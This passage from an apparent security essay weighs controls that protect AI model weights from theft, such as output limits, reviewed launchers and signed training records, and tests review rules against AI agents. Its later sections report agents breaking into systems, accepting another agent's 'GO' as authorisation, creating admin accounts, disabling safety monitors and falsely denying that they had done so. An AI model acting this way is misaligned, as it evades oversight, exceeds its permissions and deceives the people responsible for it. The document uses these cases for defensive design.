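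RAND also gives an example in which up to 50 accounts each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, 30 times the 1% limit even before the adjustment for useful size. A thief using one account would need almost 17 years to take 200 gigabytes, but thieves using all 50 would need only four months. A lab should therefore set a limit for the whole sealed area as well as for each person.

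The limit works whatever the code does, so nobody has to recognise a disguised theft. Short secrets could still get out. A researcher could also still falsify a result, although a suspicious colleague could retrieve the stored source and rerun it.

The boundary is essential, and enforcing it only with software on the same machine would be risky, because OpenAI's models found ways out of hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests. RAND's level 4 calls for hardware limits, such as cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard for RAND's highest level, also calls for a physical limit around the areas that hold weights, to prevent theft even if the other defences fail.

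Some researchers would find even a generous limit unworkable, perhaps because they need to explore thousands of images of the model's activity. For them, RAND proposes a guarded room where the computers have no outside connection and people may not bring in electronic devices. Inside, they can run any code and look at as much output as they like. RAND would admit at most 50 people to such a network and acknowledges that it is expensive and hard to scale.

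**Providing a reviewed launcher.** The lab could also write one program that loads the weights and offers a fixed set of operations. A researcher might choose the sentences to test, the model layer to examine and the number of repetitions, without writing any code that touches the weights. The launcher would work much like the safe proxies, or trusted intermediaries, that Google engineers use for administrative commands.

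A launcher lets her work at full speed as long as she changes only the parameters. When she needs an operation it doesn't offer, she has to wait for review, and under the 24-hour rule she would lose at least a day. RAND notes that much of the popular software for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, gives users full access to the weights. The lab would have to rewrite or restrict those tools before a launcher could offer them.

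Free parameters need the same careful checking as compiler options. A parameter that selects individual weights would recreate the function RAND warns about, and letting a parameter accept a formula may amount to letting it accept a program. Security specialists would need to review the launcher, and the lab should keep the output limit in case they miss something.

| | Submission | Auditable code with an output limit | Reviewed launcher |
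|---|---|---|---|
| Openly copying the weights | A reviewer would probably stop it | The program runs but can't send out a useful amount | The launcher offers no such operation |
| Disguised copying | May pass review | The same limit applies | Possible if a parameter allows too much |
| Leaking a short secret | May pass review | Not prevented | Harder, but possible if results can carry text |
| Falsifying a result | A reviewer may notice | Stored source helps a later investigation | Harder, because the researcher controls less of the code |
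| Versions in an eight-hour day | One to four | Eight | Eight, if only parameters change |

Auditable code with an output limit is the best choice for this experiment because it prevents the worst outcome, theft of the whole model, and lets the researcher keep working. A launcher would suit routine evaluations, which repeat the same operations on one model after another. Submission makes most sense when code moves from an experiment into the main training run.

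Human reviewers would then concentrate on the launcher, the sealed area and the output channel, which change far less often than experiments do. The lab would still give up BAB's central protection, because one person could run unreviewed code on sensitive data. If the boundary failed, nothing else would stop that code from taking the weights.

Better technology might eventually restore some control over the code itself. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether hardware could verify the sequence of operations a job performs, but they leave the question open for both training and interpretability work.

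### Signed records of training

BAB's provenance describes the program a job runs, not the files the job produces. For a training run, the invented lab would also want proof of which code, data and earlier weights went into the finished model. It could use such records to recognise copies and descendants of its frontier weights, and to find every later model that a sabotaged experiment had affected.

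*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that calculates a hash of every file that enters or leaves a stage of training. The stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which software it is running. When the stage ends, the system signs a record of the inputs, outputs and settings. Each record contains the hashes of the records before it, so a checker can trace a model back to its original data.

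The three researchers, all at Intel, tested a prototype by adapting two fairly small models, one of them the language model BERT. In preliminary tests, their system added less than 8% overhead to training. An 8% increase would make a 90-day training run about a week longer. But the prototype relied on protections in the main processor, and Spoczynski and colleagues write that supporting GPUs, which do most of the computation in frontier training, is still difficult. They leave training across many machines to future work.

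*Atlas* is designed for cases where one company trains a model on another's computers. A lab that runs its own cluster could start with a simpler design in which its job scheduler signs the records, just as BAB trusts Google's own build service. This design would give less protection against the people who run the scheduler, but it wouldn't need special hardware.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims about a model's code, data, software and settings before the model enters a trusted environment. The gate can allow the model, block it or quarantine it. Quarantine would be a useful addition to BAB's choice between starting and refusing a job, because a lab could hold a dataset with incomplete records until somebody had examined it. The paper sets out a plan for testing the gate but reports no results.

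A signed record can also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the lab tests and approves a training program, and somebody later changes a data-cleaning script that the record doesn't list. The program's hash still matches, but the old test no longer applies. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), which includes a replay of 714 public machine learning pipelines, warns that lists of dependencies are often wrong. If an entry is missing, the lab can end up basing a decision on the result of a different computation. Experiments are especially prone to this problem because researchers add and drop files as they go.

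*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows which data and updates went into a model's further training by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. That could help an outside regulator who isn't allowed to see the data, but a lab's own security team can usually look at the records directly. Google has also suggested extending its approach to machine learning. According to *Sentry* (2025), Google's Model Transparency initiative proposes using SLSA and Sigstore, a software signing service, for models.

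### In what order could a lab introduce it?

The lab could follow Google's advice to start with volunteers and change one thing at a time. Lees and Chuvakin also advise companies to enforce trusted builds first and add other checks later. For the invented lab, this advice suggests the following order:

1. **Move the weights and create the identities.** The lab gathers its frontier weights in a few stores that accept requests only from jobs with the right identity. Until it does this, a researcher can open the weights from her own account and avoid every check on jobs.
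2. **Protect the export service and the main training run.** They involve few jobs and long-lived code, so review costs little. The lab should test the policies on harmless jobs and then enforce them immediately, because in audit mode it would learn of a theft only after the weights had gone.
3. **Require a trusted build for every job.** A short dry run would show which teams still start scripts from shared folders. The lab needs to fix slow builds and unclear error messages at this stage, before researchers start looking for ways around the system.
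4. **Move experiments on the weights into the sealed area.** The evaluation team could volunteer, since its results are often just scores. The lab should measure how much output real experiments need before it sets the limit for everyone.
5. **Build launchers for the most common work.** By now the stored source code will show which operations researchers repeat most often, so the lab can write launchers for those and leave unusual experiments as they are.

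The lab's next frontier model would be a good place to start, because the lab could apply the four identities from the first saved version of the weights, when no stray copies exist and no old scripts depend on them. Older models could stay under the old rules for a while if the lab accepted the risk of losing them.

The lab should also test the boundary before relying on it to protect the new weights. RAND's level 4 includes software inside the protected area that repeatedly tries to connect to the internet. If it ever succeeds, the lab should stop unreviewed experiments on the weights until it has blocked that route.

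## Does the rule hold when AI agents write and launch the code?

BAB's default policy works because Google's repository generally requires a colleague to approve an engineer's code before it counts as submitted. The colleague has her own account and her own job to lose, so an engineer who wants to misuse the mail service has to deceive or recruit her. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to write and run code, can replace the author, the reviewer or both. BAB can still check where a program came from, but an approval may no longer mean that two people knew what the code contained.

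### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% covers only code merged to production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code, which make up much of what runs on a research cluster.

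In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to check the extra code.

Anthropic doesn't give a figure for how much of this code people read. It says engineers direct and review Claude's work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic also says human code review has become a bottleneck, which is mildly reassuring because reviews that nobody took seriously wouldn't cause delays. But this doesn't show whether a second person reads each change or only the engineer who asked for it. Other companies may work differently.

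### Who can still act alone?

Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical lab from the previous section wants to change the main training program. Such changes normally need a second person's approval.

| Arrangement | Who can still act alone |
|---|---|
| An agent writes the change, and the researcher who instructed it approves | The researcher |
| An agent writes the change, and the researcher and a colleague both approve | Nobody, if both of them read the code |
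| The researcher writes the change, and an agent approves | The researcher, if she can influence the agent, and anyone who controls its instructions |
| One model writes and approves the change | The model, and anyone who can direct or alter it |
| An agent launches jobs with the researcher's credentials | The agent, wherever the researcher needs no approval |

If an agent writes code and the researcher who requested it approves it, the record shows two accounts but only one person took part. She could ask the agent for code that copies the model's weights and then approve it herself. Requiring a colleague's approval would restore the original protection against one person acting alone. It would also give a second person the chance to notice anything harmful that the agent had added on its own.

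SLSA's source requirements lead to the same result, although their definitions don't mention AI agents. Source Level 4 requires either that one trusted person upload a change and another review it, or that two trusted people review it. Trusted people must be human. A change that an agent uploads under its own name therefore needs two human reviewers, but if the researcher uploads the same code under her name, only one other person has to review it.

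Requiring a second review for changes credited to agents gives engineers a reason to hide an agent's part in the work. If agents wrote 80 of a company's 100 changes and were named as the authors, the company would need 180 reviews instead of 100. Checking who wrote the code would be difficult, since even Anthropic says its system for attributing code to Claude has gaps. A company would be safer counting the people who take responsibility for a change than relying on a label saying who or what wrote it.

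SLSA's exemption for trusted robots is a poor fit for a general coding agent. The exemption applies only in explicitly defined contexts, and whoever writes an agent's instructions largely determines what the agent produces, even if nobody can change its program.

**A person writes and an agent approves.** The researcher might be able to get a change approved by editing the reviewing agent's instructions, putting a misleading comment in her code, or resubmitting the change until it passes. The engineers who maintain the agent might be able to alter it so that it approves their own changes. Even if nobody could influence the agent, only one person would have agreed to the change, so the agent's approval would be more like a passed test than a colleague's consent.

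*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes a way to keep these apart. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of things it can establish, and the system rejects any claim outside that list. A language model's review can count as evidence about the code, but it can never establish that the reviewer was organisationally independent of the author. Koch presents this as a design and doesn't claim it has proved better in production.

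A lab could use the same model to write a change and then review it in a separate session. Koch accepts that a fresh session can reduce the model's bias towards its earlier conclusion, but not that it makes the reviewer independent. Both sessions use the same weights, so an insider who had tampered with the weights could influence both the author and the reviewer.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 give some evidence of how readily one agent accepts another's approval. Most of the activity came from agents running on a single research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was probably unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation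 and continued. Agents did sometimes refuse each other. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset and asked for consent or a veto, another clearly vetoed it. But a company can't base a security rule on agents' approvals if an agent may accept approval from any other agent.

**An agent launches jobs with a person's credentials.** Under BAB, an agent could submit jobs with a researcher's credentials, but those jobs would still have to meet the policy, so neither the agent nor the researcher could run unreviewed code as main-training. On a typical Slurm cluster, however, the agent could open every file that the researcher can.

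Agents already do useful work on clusters. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

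BAB's default policy would require review of each new setting. If Claude had tested ten settings and each review had taken four hours, the average at Google, the reviews alone would have taken 40 hours. A lab could avoid most of this delay by creating an identity for diagnostic jobs, with a list of settings people had approved in advance and no access to valuable weights.

### Separate identities for agents

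An agent that uses a researcher's credentials also makes the logs less useful. Its jobs appear under her name, even if she never saw them, so investigators can't separate her actions from the agent's. If she submitted a malicious job herself, she could blame the agent.

A lab could instead give each agent its own identity for one task, record who started it, and let the identity expire when the task ends. The agent could then have less access than the researcher. For example, it might be able to start small experiments but not read the frontier weights, even if the researcher could. The lab could also use the identity to mark the agent as an author in the repository and avoid counting it as a second person.

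BAB's service identities wouldn't provide all of this automatically. BAB could check an agent's own code before it starts, but the agent's commands would come after that check, much like functions sent to a running Ray cluster. Google forbids its hardened workloads to start new jobs. A lab that uses agents to run experiments couldn't do the same, but it could restrict which identities an agent's jobs may run under.

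Separate identities help only if agents can't create new ones. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the July incident that staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created on a shared software server.

### What the July incident tests

During the July incident, agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Starting on 9 July, they tried to make an internal software store supply their container image under the name of a trusted one. They planted the image, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it.

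BAB's provenance check should stop this kind of substitution. The planted image had a trusted name, but its hash wouldn't have matched the trusted image's build record. OpenAI writes that a newly started container could have fetched the image and run it automatically. This suggests that the containers used for these tests had no comparable check in July.

A launch check would have been much less useful once agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. The administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can usually change or remove its admission rules. The agents had also reached credentials for the services that stored secrets and managed access, so withholding a certificate from an unapproved job might not have kept them from the data. Even a ban on unilateral access, like Google's for its foundational services, limits only what an account can legitimately do, and the agents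 were exploiting software flaws.

The agents also used those credentials to change OpenAI's cloud network. OpenAI writes that they created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and that these may have exposed part of its internal research systems to the internet. BAB's rule on reviewed configuration covers the settings a job starts with, so it wouldn't have stopped these changes. To stop them, the cloud service would have had to reject unreviewed network changes, even from someone with administrator credentials.

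Outsiders have little independent evidence about this part of the incident. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers only 26 June to 13 July, so it ends six days before the agents took over the cluster.

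The attack on Hugging Face also shows why the timing of review matters. On 13 July, agents altered one of the company's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change. The change was never merged, but the request triggered the repository's automated checks, which ran code for the agents. This would not have broken a rule that covers only merged code. Test systems have to run code that nobody has approved yet, so they need their own identity with very little access.

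### What the October cases test

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the first happened on 3 October, when an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The agent had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

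OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. While moving a program to a new setup, an agent removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to make it match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the connection. In both cases the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

The requirement most relevant to the first case is reviewed configuration. If the alerts depended on a setting that the cluster checked at launch, a job with the alerts turned off would have needed someone else's approval. A reviewer would probably have questioned a line that stopped messages to the security team. But the agent was repairing a testing system, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Companies often apply looser rules to test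 systems than to live ones.

Human review may have been less reliable in the second case, because a missing line is harder to notice than a suspicious one. An automatic rule would work better there. BAB lets teams add their own requirements, so a policy could block any program whose build record didn't include the approved monitoring component. The agent's false statement wouldn't affect the result, because the check would be on the program rather than the agent's description of it. A determined author could still include the component without using it, so the rule would work best against the sort of omission OpenAI described.

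ABC News doesn't report whether another person approved either change or what data the programs could reach, so we can't tell whether OpenAI had no relevant rule, had one that didn't cover these jobs, or had one that a reviewer failed to apply. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. A check at launch is well suited to catching such cases, provided agents can't change the policy it enforces.

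The cases also suggest that agents shouldn't be able to use an emergency override. An agent can write a plausible justification in seconds, and if it reads a routine instruction too broadly, it might sincerely cite that instruction as its justification.

### Is a second approval still worth anything?

OpenAI says the October behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. A rule like BAB's can work without an explanation because it doesn't depend on the motives of the code's author. In SLSA, the principle is "trust code, not individuals", on the grounds that code is static and can be analysed.

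There is a strong argument that agents make the rule more necessary, because a company may run thousands of copies of a model and can't interview each one or rely on its fear of dismissal. It also can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. Staff from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the July incident found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most severe examples, an agent submitted malicious code for review with a misleading description. A reviewer would have had to read the code itself to have a chance of catching it.

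The opposing argument is that people can't read code as fast as agents write it, so their approval becomes a formality. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing a colleague's code. If the colleague now merges eight times as much, reviewing it with the same care would take the whole working day. The colleague also has to read the code, because she no longer writes it herself. One employee quoted by Anthropic hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

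Large batches of small changes are also hard to review. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer overseeing the project estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. At 15 minutes per fix, a second person would have needed 200 hours, or five working weeks, to review them. Anthropic doesn't report how closely anyone read them. A reviewer of such a batch would be tempted to read only a sample or the agent's summaries. Careless approval was already a weakness when people wrote all the code.

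Both arguments are persuasive, but they apply to different parts of BAB. Trusted builds, hash checks and job identities run on computers, so a company can apply them to ten times as many programs without anyone having to review code faster. Human approval doesn't scale this way, so a company that requires it for every agent-written change will probably get many approvals from people who haven't read the code, and its records won't show which approvals those are.

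The invented lab would do better to require careful human review of fewer changes, such as code that enters the main training run or exports weights, and any change to a policy or a safety monitor. The October changes would fall into the last group. If the lab also made agents submit such changes separately, instead of inside a large migration, a reviewer could read each one in minutes.

Agents would also put pressure on the lab to raise its automatic limit on total output, which would make the weights easier to steal. If agents increased the lab's 400 daily experiments on the frontier weights to 4,000, each experiment's share of the limit would fall from about 14 kilobytes to 1.4, enough for about 200 numbers. Dividing the limit among agents wouldn't be enough to prevent theft, because agents in the July incident pooled their work across tests that were supposed to be separate. The lab would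 still have to enforce one limit on everything that leaves the sealed area.
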